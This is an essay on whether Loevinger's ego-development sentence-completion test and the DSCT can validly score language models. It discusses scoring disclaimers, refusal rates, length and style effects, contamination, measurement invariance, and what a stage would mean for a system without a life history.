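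Hy and Loevinger, as quoted by Zavarella, advise raters to score "what the person meant to say" and to take the answer at face value. Read that way, the model's answer states a fact about the model and shows nothing about how it would describe a relationship.

A longer version is even harder to score: "As an AI, I have no mother, but many people find theirs both a comfort and a source of conflict." The rater must decide whether the opening clause counts as an idea. If it does, the answer may be a true compound, which scores one stage above its highest element. If it is a stock phrase, like "love and understanding" in the manual's example about a good wife, it adds nothing to the score. Anyone who has used a chatbot would probably call it a stock phrase, but a rater who knew only human answers might count it as an idea. Nine such decisions in one protocol could be enough to raise the total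 rating from E6 to E7.

A disclaimer about being an AI might turn up in hundreds of protocols, which would give researchers the kind of data Loevinger lacked when only one person had given an answer. They could give the disclaimer its own category and place it as her group placed most of its categories, by checking how the writers who gave that answer scored on the rest of the test. But those scores would still come from a manual made for people.

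### Stems about mothers, sex and work

Loevinger's stems presuppose a human life, and some presuppose a particular kind. She wrote a separate form for men because stems such as "A woman's body…" suited them badly, and other researchers later changed or replaced some stems to make a version for adolescents. Researchers have therefore long adapted the stems to new kinds of respondents. When a stem doesn't fit a language model, the model can answer in character or refuse, or the researcher can reword the stem.

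Answers in character are the easiest to score. If a model completes "My mother and I…" with "are close, though we argue about small things", the rater will find plenty of similar answers in the manual. But the rater is then scoring a fictional relationship with a fictional mother. Lu and Huang's instruction to ignore being an AI encourages this kind of answer. It is not always clear whether a model is answering in character or as a model. "My conscience bothers me if… I let someone down" could come from a person, from a model playing one, or from a model describing how it is supposed to treat its users.

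Models refuse often enough to matter, at least on questionnaires. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven questionnaires in Chinese and English, five times in each language, with instructions to answer as an AI. They tried each item up to five times before recording it as unanswered. Overall, 13.3% of items still had no valid answer, ranging from 1.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 37.8% for DeepSeek V3.2. Every model left more items unanswered in English than in Chinese.

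Valid answers were missing most often on items that called for self-description. Models gave no valid answer to 36% of the items on one extraversion scale and 27% on emotional stability, but to fewer than 3.4% on dominance or excuses for wrongdoing. Shao and colleagues warn that an unanswered item may reflect a refusal, a statement that the item doesn't apply to an AI, or an answer in the wrong format. Sentence completion gives a model more freedom, because it can explain that a question doesn't apply instead of failing to pick an option.

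If models did leave stems blank at such rates, Loevinger's rule of scoring blanks as E4 would distort their ratings. In Madl and Cook-Greuter's main sample, people left only 702 of 30,636 completions blank, or about 2%. At DeepSeek's rate, a model would leave about 14 of 36 stems blank. A model that would otherwise have given twelve answers at E7 or above would then give about seven, which is below the cutoff of nine, so the blanks alone would lower its rating from E7 to E6. The effect would also differ between models, since refusal rates vary so much even within one company's range.

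Rewording the stems avoids both problems but creates a new one. Xiao and colleagues left out Loevinger's stems on gender roles, sex and family, such as "A wife/husband should…", because they considered them invasive in an online test and irrelevant to how complex a person's thinking is. They wrote two stems for each of ten kinds of experience that Kegan's interview covers, including anger, success, loss and change, with one in the first person and one about someone else. A model can complete the stems about someone else without describing a life it doesn't have.

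However, new stems have no sample answers. Zavarella had to sort 627 human answers to produce a manual for a single stem, and a stem written for models, such as "When a user is angry with me…", would have no human answers to sort. STAGES avoids this problem because its raters ask the same questions whatever the stem. It is therefore the most practical existing system for reworded stems, although its questions were also developed using human answers.

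A simpler option is to keep Loevinger's wording but score opinion stems about the world, such as "Rules are…" and "When people are helpless…", separately from biographical stems about the writer's own life, such as "My mother and I…". People's answers to as few as ten stems are internally consistent, so a subset of opinion stems might be enough. If a model scored at E6 on the opinion stems and E4 on the biographical ones, the gap would probably come from the stems. The DSCT's two halves allow a similar comparison, because each pair covers the same kind of experience.

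### Long answers and careful sentences

Critics have suspected that sentence-completion tests reward people for writing a lot. Madl and Cook-Greuter's results support part of this objection. They wrote software that rates the complexity of a person's language from features such as sentence structure, variety of vocabulary, and connecting words like "although" and "because". They calibrated it on 155 paragraphs and 2,344 online comments that people had rated for integrative complexity, which is how far a writer distinguishes and connects different points of view.

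In the 851 protocols that Cook-Greuter scored, language complexity correlates with stage at 0.88. The correlation falls to 0.56 with the number of words held constant, so length explains only part of it. Stage also depends on more than complexity, since a classifier that used only language complexity assigned the right stage to 63.2% of the protocols, compared with 86.1% for the full pipeline.

These figures also imply that length itself is closely related to stage. If L is language complexity, W the number of words and S the stage, the correlation between L and S with W held constant is

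r(LS·W) = (r(LS) − r(LW)·r(SW)) ÷ √[(1 − r(LW)²)(1 − r(SW)²)]

With r(LS) at 0.88 and the result at 0.56, the correlation between length and stage, r(SW), must be at least about 0.8, whatever the value of r(LW). Sorting these people by how much they wrote would put them in roughly the same order as Cook-Greuter's ratings. The failure of the word-count classifier in the same article doesn't contradict this, because such a classifier relies mainly on which words people choose.

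For people, the connection between longer answers and higher scores is mostly reasonable. An answer that weighs two considerations needs more words than one that gives a verdict, and few people write a long answer unless they have something to say. Length is a poor guide at the very top of the scale, where Madl and Cook-Greuter note that a deliberately simple answer may be typical.

A model's answers can be long for other reasons. Its developer may have trained it to write full sentences, or the prompt may have included a long example. Adding "in about 40 words" to the instructions would change the length of every answer without changing the model.

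Style could have a similar effect. Assistants often give a reason and then a qualification, as in this invented answer: "Rules are… important because they help people live together, although we should question them when they stop serving their purpose." Software that measures complexity would probably rate this highly because it has subordinate clauses beginning with "because" and "although". A rater using the manual might also give it at least E5, since the writer allows for exceptions.

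In Zavarella's manual for "People who step out of line at work…", a small addition can move an answer to a later stage. Answers saying that such people should be reprimanded are scored Conformist (E4). Answers saying that they should be corrected appropriately are scored Self-Aware (E5), because they add the idea that the response should fit the case. "Have a reason" is another Self-Aware category. People who write these things have usually thought about the offender's situation, but an assistant may write "appropriately" or "may have a reason" about nearly anyone, because its training favours tact.

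Fluent, balanced prose could raise a model's stage through style alone. This is an inference from how the measures work, and nobody appears to have tested it on model text. A direct test could start with human answers whose stages are already known. A model would rewrite each answer in its usual style without adding ideas, and a person would check that it hadn't added any. Raters would then score both versions without knowing which was which. The average difference between the two scores would be an estimate of how much style contributes.

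Madl and Cook-Greuter's pipeline offers a second test, because it scores language complexity separately from qualities such as emotional integration and relational maturity. In people, these scores tend to rise together. If a model scored like people at E8 on language complexity but like people at E6 on the other qualities, style would be the likely explanation. If all its scores matched the same stage, the result would be harder to interpret, because assistants have also learned to write warmly about relationships and values.

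### Thirty-six answers at the same stage

The rules for combining 36 scores into one depend on how a person's scores are usually spread. Murray found that this spread was very similar at every level of development in his 740 protocols. People with the same average therefore tend to have about the same number of high answers, and rules that give extra credit for those answers rank people in much the same order as a simple average.

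Two invented protocols show the effect of a different spread. The cutoffs are the same as in the earlier worked example: six answers for E8, nine for E7 and fourteen for E6.

| Protocol | E4 | E5 | E6 | E7 | E8 | Item sum | Ogive rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 0 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 216 | E6 |
| Spread | 4 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 216 | E7 |

Both protocols average exactly 6. The spread protocol has twelve answers at E7 or above, which is enough for E7, but its four answers at E8 are too few for E8. The uniform protocol has no answers above E6. Moving two more of the spread protocol's answers to each end, so that six are at E4 and six at E8, would raise it to E8 without changing the item sum.

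The rule should work this way for a person, because it gives credit for answers that are hard to produce by luck. A uniform protocol has no such answers above E6.

Other scoring rules give different results for the uniform protocol. The item-sum range for E6 ends at 200, so a sum of 216 puts the writer above E6 even though not one answer is. The ranges suit people whose total rating is E6, because such people usually give a good many E5 and E4 answers as well. Murray's proposed replacement for the ogive rule errs in the other direction. It is

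core stage = 1.2 × (average of the six highest scores) − 1

On the STAGES scale, where E6 corresponds to 3.5, the uniform protocol gets 1.2 × 3.5 − 1 = 3.2, which is lower than every answer in it. The spread protocol gets 4.2, a little above the equivalent of E7. Murray used human protocols to choose the numbers in the formula so that its results would match ogive ratings on average. In human protocols, the six best answers are normally well above the rest.

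The ogive rating therefore places one uniform protocol at E6, the item sum places it above E6, and the core stage places it below. This matters for models because Gemini's simulated protocols were unusually uniform, though it is unknown whether default responses are equally uniform. The problem does not affect the published DSCT ratings, because Gemini judged each questionnaire as a whole and used no cutoffs, but it will affect anyone who scores a model with Loevinger's or Murray's rules.

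Uniform answers also make a model's rating more vulnerable to a rater's bias. If all 36 answers are E6 and a rater scores nine of them one stage too high, perhaps because they are well phrased, the protocol's rating rises to E7. The simplest precaution is to publish the number of completions at each stage along with the total.

### Respondents who may have read the manual

Few people who take the test know how raters score it, and studying the theory closely seems to raise people's scores. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, call the equivalent problem in models data contamination. A model trained on the test items may reproduce what it memorised, and its answers may then reveal little about how it would otherwise respond.

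At least some of the material is easy to find. Loevinger's stems are on the web, and Xiao and colleagues printed them in an appendix with their own. Loevinger's manual is a commercial book, but Zavarella's thesis, which arranges hundreds of real answers by stage, has been in an open archive for years. Descriptions of the stages are much more common than either. We don't know which of these any particular model has learned from.

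Loevinger's formula shows why it matters whether a writer has studied the manual. In the earlier example, four typical answers were enough for 95% confidence because people at other stages gave such answers only 5% of the time. If writers who had studied the manual gave such answers 15% of the time without being at the stage, four would justify only 29% confidence, and 95% confidence would take twelve. If they gave such answers as often as people at the stage do, no number of them would be enough.

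Copying should be fairly easy to detect. In Madl and Cook-Greuter's check, only 1.2% of human answers matched an example in the manual, and the matching answers had a median length of 8 words including the stem, compared with 15 for all completions. Those figures provide a baseline for chance matches. If 10% of a model's answers matched the manual, or several of the matches were 30 words long, the model would almost certainly have memorised some of the manual.

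A model that has learned what late-stage answers sound like may never repeat an example, though. Unpublished stems would help to show how much of the effect depends on the familiar test. A researcher would write 20 new stems on the same subjects as the old ones, keep them off the web, and give both sets to people and to models. Since the new stems might simply be harder, the important quantity is the difference between two differences:

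D = (models' average on old stems − on new stems) − (people's average on old stems − on new stems)

If D is clearly above zero, familiarity with the old stems is raising the models' scores. The models should run on the researcher's own computers so no company can store the new stems and train on them.

A D near zero would make memorised stems an unlikely explanation, but a model that had learned the theory could still apply it to any stem. Testing for that requires comparing models that differ in what they were trained on. Madl and Cook-Greuter's Qwen2.5 rater, before and after its training on the manual, provides a suitable pair. If both versions took the test, any difference in their stages would show how training on the manual affects a model's own completions. The effect might be small, because the training taught the model to interpret answers, not to write them.

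### Testing whether a score means the same thing

All these problems affect what psychologists call measurement invariance, which requires a test to measure the same thing in the same way in every group that takes it. For one stem, the requirement can be put as an equation:

score = a + b × (writer's stage) + random error

Here *a* is the level at which scores on that stem start, and *b* is how steeply they rise with stage. If *a* and *b* are the same for people and models, a person and a model at the same stage will get the same score on average. If style raises *a* by half a stage for models, a model will score half a stage above an equally developed person. Comparing the DSCT averages of 3.81 for models and 3.44 for people as levels of development assumes that style hasn't raised the models' scores in this way.

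Invariance can fail even when a test looks reliable. Zavarella describes a study by Hansell and colleagues in which people took Loevinger's test either on paper or by telephone. Reliability and validity were similar in both formats, but scores were significantly lower by telephone. Another study found no difference between spoken and written answers, so the effect is uncertain. If it is real, moving the test from paper to telephone changed *a*, and the reliability figures would not have shown it.

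When Shao and colleagues switched their questionnaires between Chinese and English, some of a model's scores rose and others fell. The translation could have caused this, or the model may respond differently in each language, and the two can't be distinguished from the scores alone. Shao and colleagues also compared the models' scores on one personality questionnaire with human data, but they treat the human scores as a point of reference, not as proof that the traits are equivalent.

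A full test of invariance for ego development would need several hundred protocols from each group, with a human score for every completion. A hundred protocols from one model can't substitute for protocols from a hundred people, because they show how much that model varies from run to run rather than how respondents differ in development. Each model would therefore count as one respondent, represented by a single protocol or an average, and the 29 models in the DSCT study would be far too few.

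Testing one stem at a time would be more practical. A researcher would match people and models on their average score for the other 35 stems, then compare their scores on the remaining one. If models scored a stage lower than matched people on "My mother and I…", that stem would be biased against them. Ye and colleagues point out that discussion of such item bias has mostly concerned the use of models to test people, where the worry is fairness between groups of test-takers. The method can also be used to compare models with people, but raters shouldn't know who wrote an answer, and any answer beginning "As an AI" would reveal that.

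A serious limitation of this method is that it can't detect a bias that affects every stem equally, because it looks for stems that behave differently from the rest. If polished prose raised a model's score on every stem by half a stage, the researcher would match the model with people half a stage more developed, and no single stem would stand out. Detecting that kind of bias requires other evidence, such as the experiment with rewritten human answers, which would estimate the effect of style on *a* directly.

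### Describing the text without measuring its author

Someone who uses the manual on model text could reply that most of this is irrelevant. A readability formula can give a tax form the grade level of a seventeen-year-old without implying that a seventeen-year-old wrote it. Similarly, "E6" could describe how an answer handles rules, reasons and other people, regardless of who or what produced it. Xiao and colleagues take this position when they define a stage as a property of a response's structure.

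The reply is sound within limits. If the score describes only the text, it matters much less that some stems mention mothers and consciences, or whether the model has studied the manual. Such a description could help compare two prompts, or check whether a chatbot's writing will seem too simple or too abstract to its users.

Scoring a model's text still requires raters who apply the manual consistently, and raters don't always do so even with human text. In Madl and Cook-Greuter's comparison, 354 completions shared their wording with a manual example, of which 248 had the same stage as the example and 106 had a different one. Some examples may have come from older versions of the manual or from other publications, but 106 mismatches is surprisingly high for identical sentences. Zavarella found a similar inconsistency in her data, where "annoy me" was scored as Self-Protective and "irritate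 me" as Conformist until she changed the second to match the first.

Nobody has yet measured how well human raters agree when they score default model responses. Two people agreed closely on Gemini's simulated protocols, but those came from prompts that described a particular stage. Disclaimers about being an AI would probably cause the most disagreement, so raters would need a written rule for scoring them before they started.

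A description of text also supports fewer conclusions than people usually want to draw. A researcher can use it to say that one model's answers scored at a later stage than another's on the same stems and at the same length, but not that a model is more mature than the average person. That second claim is about the model and the person rather than their answers, and it depends on the score meaning the same thing for both.

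## Whether a stage means anything for a system with no life history

Calling a model more mature than a person assumes that the model has a stage of ego development. Loevinger meant her stages as steps in growing up, and a language model has had no childhood or adult life. Whether it can have a stage depends partly on what the theory claims about people, and psychologists dispute some of those claims.

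### What makes a stage developmental

In Loevinger's theory, people go through the stages in a fixed order, and each stage builds on the one before. To judge a group's rules by their own standards (E6), people must already know what it is to live by those rules (E4). *Brain Structure and Functional Connectivity Correlate with Psychosocial Development in Contemplative Practitioners* describes the process as a series of hierarchical changes that begins at birth, each producing a more complex understanding of oneself and the world.

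Loevinger also expected a stage to be coherent. Cohn and Westenberg (2004) explain in *Intelligence and Maturity* that the word "stage" implies an underlying structure to personality. A person's answer about rules should therefore help predict how they will write about their mother.

Children's predictions about a balance scale show what strong evidence for stages looks like. The child sees weights hanging at various distances from the middle and predicts which side will go down. Younger children only count the weights. Older ones also notice distance but don't know how to combine the two, so they guess when one side has more weight and the other has its weight further out. When the heavier side goes down in these problems, the younger children are right every time and the older ones are often wrong. A change of rule can explain why the more advanced children do worse, which a single scale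 of ability can't easily do. Loevinger's test has no items where more developed people should score lower, because its manual gives the more developed answer a higher score on every stem.

### Following people over time

To test whether the order of stages is fixed, researchers have to test the same people repeatedly. *Adolescent Ego-Development Trajectories and Young Adult Relationship Outcomes* (Hennighausen, Hauser and colleagues, 2004) used a project that began in 1978 and followed high-risk and low-risk adolescents, who took a measure of ego development every year from age 14 to 17. The researchers defined five trajectories on theoretical grounds, some of stability and some of change, and traced them in the data. At 25, the participants gave an interview about their close relationships, and two peers rated each of them for resilience and hostility.

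A later analysis from the same project covered people who had stayed below the Conformist stage throughout adolescence. By 25, some were still below it, while others had reached it or gone beyond. Those who had advanced did better on several measures of relationships and inner life, and their family interactions at 14 had already differed in some ways from those of the others.

*Change in ego development, coping, and symptomatology from adolescence to emerging adulthood* followed 98 people for ten years and describes several trajectories. It links changes in ego development to changes in coping and psychological symptoms.

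These studies show that people's stages change as they grow up and that these changes correlate with other parts of their lives. They are weaker evidence that the stages come in a fixed order. If someone tests below Conformist at 17 and beyond it at 25, the two results can't show whether they passed through Conformist or skipped it.

Small drops between tests are just as hard to interpret. Suppose nobody changes, and each test has a 10% chance of placing a person one stage too high and a 10% chance of placing them one stage too low. The second score will be lower than the first for 17% of people and higher for another 17%. A researcher who saw only the scores could mistake the first group for people who had regressed and the second for people who had grown.

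There is even less evidence about the later stages. In *Ego Development and Personality Change in Adulthood*, Helson and Roberts (1994) studied 90 women who took Loevinger's test at 43, and looked back at how women at different levels had changed. They had only one ego-development score per woman, so they could not observe anyone moving from one stage to the next. Most samples also include few people at E7 or above, which leaves few such moves to study. The newest models in the DSCT study scored roughly in this range.

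### Critics of a single path

Van den Daele (1974), in *Ego Development and Preferential Judgment in Life-Span Perspective*, complained that most theories of the time assumed a single route to a single end. On such a theory, people can differ only in how fast they move along that route. If there are several routes, it would be a mistake to score an answer as E6 because it resembles E7 in one way and E5 in another.

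Another problem is that only a minority of people reach Loevinger's last stage, which is odd for a sequence that is supposed to describe human development in general. Her defenders can answer that the stages can have a fixed order even if most people stop before the last one.

Other critics suspect that the test measures a more familiar trait, such as openness to experience or intelligence. In a study of men aged 35 to 80, ego level was related to seven of ten measures of openness, and to no measure of neuroticism or extraversion. A trait psychologist could conclude that high scorers are simply more open to experience. As for intelligence, two critics predicted in 1997 that tests of ego development would add little to ordinary ability tests.

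Cohn and Westenberg combined 52 correlations between ego level and intelligence, from 5,648 people. The average was .30 (95% interval .27 to .32), so the two share about 9% of their variation. Correcting for unreliable measurement raised the average only slightly. In people, then, ego development is related to intelligence but clearly distinct from it.

On balance, the human evidence supports treating the stages as a rough sequence, at least up to the middle of the scale. Support is much weaker for the claim that one structure produces all of a person's answers. Researchers would need that claim to hold for models in order to infer anything general about a model from 20 or 36 completed sentences.

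### The score as a description of the text

A model's score could describe the text it wrote, the character it presents, or the system itself. Each is a stronger claim than the one before it and needs more evidence.

Xiao and colleagues take the most cautious position, that a stage describes the answers and not the respondent, even when the respondent is a person. This assumes only that raters can recognise a structure in the text and agree about it. The main argument for this reading is that raters see only the text, so a claim about the text doesn't depend on any theory of what produced it.

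Hardly anyone cares about 20 particular sentences. People want to know what a model will write in future, and a description of one text doesn't cover later ones. Even Xiao and colleagues sometimes go beyond describing the text. They suggest that late-stage models may interpret other people's answers from the perspective of that stage, which is a claim about the model, since a text can't interpret anything.

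Agreement between human raters on default completions would support the text reading. Evidence that the label is useful would also help. Since Xiao and colleagues are interested in how users take up what chatbots write, a researcher could give people advice written at different stages and test how well they understand it. If stage predicted understanding better than length and reading difficulty did, it would be worth reporting even if it revealed nothing about the model.

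### The score as a property of a character

*Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) suggests thinking of a chatbot as a system playing a part. The underlying model learned to continue text, and post-training and the prompt lead it to continue as a particular character would, usually a helpful assistant. When the chatbot writes "I", the word belongs to that character, as a line in a play belongs to the part and not to the actor. On this account, an ego-development stage assigned from the chatbot's answers also belongs to the character.

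Characters can have stages. Mr Collins, the clergyman in *Pride and Prejudice* who defers to his patroness on every subject, would make a good Conformist, but nobody would conclude that Jane Austen was one. The character reading also makes sense of the persona experiments, in which Gemini could write at nearly every stage from 2 to 5. Each prompt gave it a different character to play, and its default stage belongs to the character it plays when no prompt assigns one.

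The main objection is that there may not be one definite character. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot claims to have thought of an object and answers yes or no to each question. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, because it had never settled on one. A model completing the DSCT may likewise have settled on no particular character. If so, a single protocol would show only one of several characters the model could have presented.

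Questionnaire studies suggest that models' default characters have become steadier. Speed (2023), in *Assessing the nature of large language models*, tested mainly GPT-3.5 and found large variation over repeated tests, which she would not expect from a human-like personality. The nine newer models that Shao and colleagues tested gave much more consistent answers. Runs of the same model were much more alike than runs of different models, and the researchers could usually identify the model from its answers. The profiles still changed with the prompt and the language, though, and choosing numbers on a questionnaire leaves less room for variation than writing sentences does.

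A stronger test would use Kegan's own method, the Subject-Object Interview, which takes 60 to 90 minutes. The interviewer keeps asking why something mattered until it is clear which assumptions the person can and can't examine. A researcher could have a model complete the DSCT, interview it in a separate conversation, and repeat this many times. Raters who had seen only the interviews would assign a stage to each. If the interview and DSCT ratings consistently matched and stayed at the same stage, it would be reasonable to say that the model's default character had one. If the model's answers became less sophisticated when the interviewer kept asking why, the DSCT score would have described only a style of answering.

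### The score as a property of the system

The most ambitious reading is that the trained network itself has a stage, which stays the same whichever character it is playing. This claim faces a demanding standard in *The Concept of Validity*, where Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if and only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations with other tests are not enough, because two tests can be correlated without either measuring what its name suggests.

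Loevinger's own theory has some trouble meeting this standard. According to Cohn and Westenberg, she regarded the ego as an abstraction, not an existing structure, and an abstraction can't cause anyone to write anything. A defender could reply that "ego" is only a convenient name for each person's habitual way of organising experience, which does exist and affects what they write. Defending the system reading would require finding something in the network that plays the same causal role.

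The best argument that a stage means something for a system with no life history starts with the fact that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 3 answered the same stems under the same prompt and were rated two stages apart. Unless the gap is due to chance or to the rater, a difference between the two systems caused it.

A difference in scores between models could easily reflect something other than ego development. If one developer trained its model to write longer sentences and to mention its values, that training would change its scores without changing its ego development. The experiments with personas create a further problem, since the same weights produced text at stage 2 and at stage 5. There is probably a highest stage at which a system can write, but that limit measures skill, just as a novelist's ability to write convincing saints and thugs shows skill rather than the novelist's own character.

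Evidence that a stage describes the system itself would have to come from inside the network. Researchers can sometimes find a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a topic or tone, then strengthen or weaken it and observe how the output changes. To support the claim, they would need a pattern that raised or lowered the stage of completions on every subject without changing their length or vocabulary. The pattern would also have to affect how the model handled real requests and be stronger in models that score higher by default. A pattern that only added phrases like "on the other hand" would support the suspicion that the score measures style.

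Not everyone defines validity so strictly. Under the US professional standards for psychological testing, validity depends on how well the evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score. By that standard, a DSCT rating could be valid for sorting texts but not for describing the systems that wrote them. Ye and colleagues adopt a similar compromise for the whole field. They define a construct such as personality in a model as a "synthetic behavioral manifestation", meaning a systematic pattern in its responses, and they explicitly do not assume that models have developmental histories.

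### Does a stage require a history?

A quick argument seems to rule out stages for models altogether:

1. An ego stage is a step in a developmental sequence.
2. Nobody can be at a step without having gone through the earlier ones.
3. A language model has gone through none of them.
4. A language model therefore has no ego stage.

The argument depends on its second premise, which could be true in two ways. Some descriptions require a particular history. A veteran is someone who has served, so a person who learned everything a soldier knows without ever serving would not be a veteran. Other descriptions usually come with a particular history but don't require it. People normally become fluent in French by learning it, but someone who woke up one morning speaking perfect French would be fluent too.

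In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, creating an exact physical copy of him. If Davidson had been at E7, the copy would complete all 36 stems exactly as he would have, and a rater would place it at E7 too. Davidson thought the copy's words would mean nothing, since it had never learned them from contact with the world. If he was right, the copy has no stage either, because its sentences don't express a way of understanding anything. Many philosophers find this hard to accept and would say that the copy understands as much as the original.

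Loevinger's practice is closer to the second view. Her raters score a single protocol without asking how the person reached a stage, and she defined each stage by the capacities and concerns a person has now. Even the idea that each stage builds on the last can describe a person's present abilities, since someone at a late stage can still recognise and use earlier ways of thinking. Judging by how the test works, a life history usually causes a stage but is not part of its definition, so lacking one does not prove that a model has no stage.

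The lack of a life history also limits what a rater can infer from a sentence, which is a more damaging problem in practice. When a person writes one E7 sentence, a rater can guess a good deal about the rest of that person, because the abilities involved tend to develop together over many years. A model learned to write the sentence in some other way and may lack the abilities that usually accompany it in people, so the rater has much less reason to infer anything beyond the sentence.

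Models can refer to a past they don't have. In *Human Shadows in Machine Minds*, Csigó and Cserey (2026) showed the ten Rorschach inkblots once to each of three models. One card reminded Grok 3 of "those artsy projects we did in school". The researchers treat this as storytelling, not autobiographical memory, and note that in a person such references would probably count as confabulation. Grok needed a prompt telling it to respond as a human test-taker, which invites such inventions. GPT-4o had no such prompt and still mentioned "childhood stories", but the phrase may not refer to a childhood of its own. Csigó and Cserey warn against taking any of these responses as evidence of an inner world.

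### Could training count as growing up?

Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. These copies, called checkpoints, are the closest thing a model has to a childhood, since each is the same network after further training. If the model's sentence completions moved through Loevinger's stages in order from one checkpoint to the next, the third premise of the argument above would look less certain.

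A language model may learn the stages in a different order from a child, who starts at the bottom of the scale. Models tend to learn common patterns before rare ones, and most of what people write on these tests is in the middle of the scale. If training texts are at all similar, a model might first learn to write like a Conformist or a Self-Aware person, and only later learn to imitate both the very early and the very late stages. This is a guess, but an experiment could easily show if it is wrong.

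The experiment would begin with a model whose developer has published its checkpoints. The researcher would have to leave out very early checkpoints that can't produce a grammatical sentence, or progress in grammar would look like progress in maturity. The researcher would collect many sets of completions of a fixed length from each remaining checkpoint and have people score them in random order. Retraining the model on the same texts in a different order would show whether the sequence of stages was fixed or depended on the order of the texts. Post-training would need separate treatment because it gives the model a new character within a short time, so a jump from E5 to E7 at that point would look more like a change of role than like development.

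Integral Life, Lu and Huang, and Xiao and colleagues all tested finished models, so none of their studies contains results from checkpoints. The DSCT study found a rise with release date, but it compared different models, so the rise doesn't show that any one model developed. Every model in the study could have kept the same stage from its first coherent sentence to its release while the average rose from year to year. Two versions of a product might be something like one respondent tested twice if the company made the newer one by training the older one further, but outsiders usually don't know whether it did.

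### What a score predicts

A score can be useful even if nobody agrees about what it measures, provided that it predicts something, as ego level does in people. Cohn and Westenberg reviewed 16 studies that related ego level to outcomes such as aggressive behaviour after controlling for intelligence, and 94% of the tests were significant. That percentage doesn't show how large the effects were, and it may be too high if researchers were less likely to publish nonsignificant results.

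The link is weak for other outcomes. Osin and colleagues report that correlations between ego development and well-being rarely reach .20, and Loevinger did not expect them to be large. She regarded maturity and mental health as distinct and directly related only at the low end of the scale.

For models, the closest evidence comes from studies that compare what a model reports about itself with what it does. Most of them found little connection:

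- *The Personality Illusion* (2025) compared self-reported traits with behaviour in five tasks. For small and medium-sized models, the relationships went in the expected direction about as often as chance would predict. Even for the leading models of the time, they did so only sporadically.
- *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared models' answers to standard questionnaires on values and personality with profiles based on how likely each model was to generate various responses. As the title indicates, the questionnaires gave a misleading picture.
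- *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) had models rate statements about their own preferences, then put them in situations based on the same statements. Within individual models the relationship was inconsistent. For several traits it was negative, so that models tended to show less of a trait in the situations based on statements they had rated higher.

All of these could have failed because the questions were made for humans. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested that explanation with 300 new items about things chatbots do, such as adding unnecessary disclaimers. He gave the items to 25 models 30 times each, and the answers formed five reliable factors. He then had 151 people and a group of model judges rate 2,500 samples of the models' writing. The people and the judges agreed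 moderately well (average correlation of .51), but the models' self-reports had almost no relation to the people's ratings (.09).

Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of .40. Because the ratings were not perfectly reliable, even a perfect questionnaire could have reached only about .56, and Contreras puts the observed correlation at 71% of that maximum. Models therefore have some ability to report how much they write, which is also the easiest of these qualities to observe.

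The models' self-reports of responsiveness correlated at .53 with the model judges' ratings but only at .18 with the human ones, and length and formatting did not explain the difference. Models can therefore agree with one another about something that people don't see. Such agreement could also explain a finding that DSCT stages assigned by Gemini predicted behaviour as judged by another model.

The question is still open. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) is about when and why self-reports do predict behaviour. None of these studies used an ego-development test, so they do not show whether a model's stage predicts anything. Sentence completion might do better than a questionnaire because it collects a sample of the model's writing rather than relying only on the model's description of itself. However, a stem such as "If I am asked to compromise…" prompts the model to describe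 itself. The approach of *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* would work here too. After a model had completed the stem, a user could press it to compromise, and raters could compare its behaviour with its completion.

Such a study would have to control for capability, just as the human studies controlled for intelligence. If stage correlates at .8 with a model's general capability, and some desirable behaviour correlates at .6 with capability, then stage and behaviour will correlate at .8 × .6 = .48 even if they have no other connection. Ego level and intelligence overlap little enough in people to leave room for separate effects, but the overlap could be much larger in models, since newer models tend to score higher and are also better at most other things. Sample size is also a problem, because with 29 models a correlation has to be about .5 for a study to have an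 80% chance of detecting it, even before correcting for capability.

### Maturity is not moral judgement

A model at stage 5 does not necessarily have better moral judgement than one at stage 3. Ego development and moral judgement are distinct even in people. They probably overlap, since Loevinger counted moral character among the things that change from stage to stage, but psychologists measure moral reasoning with separate instruments. In Kohlberg's Moral Judgment Interview, for example, people say what someone should do in a dilemma and why.

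A late ego stage shows that a person can step back from a rule and judge it by their own standards, but not that those standards are good. One invented ending to "A good boss…" is "holds himself to the standards he sets for others, knows that they will resent him for it, and doesn't let pity affect his decisions." A rater might well choose E6 or higher because the writer has independent standards and can see the matter from two sides, even though people might not want to work for such a boss.

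The DSCT excludes moral quality by design. Xiao and colleagues told their human raters to judge how a response organised experience, not its morality, intelligence or general maturity. The explanations for models' ratings also leave out moral quality. Gemini placed GPT-5.4 at stage 4 partly because it had "non-negotiable" values. The explanation did not depend on what those values were, so a model with fixed and terrible values could have received the same rating for the same reason.

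Even good moral reasoning would not guarantee good conduct, since people often explain what is right and then do something else. The studies of self-report suggest that models have a similar, possibly wider, gap between what they say and what they do. To test both, a researcher has to give a model moral cases to judge and then put it in a situation where it has to act on its answer.
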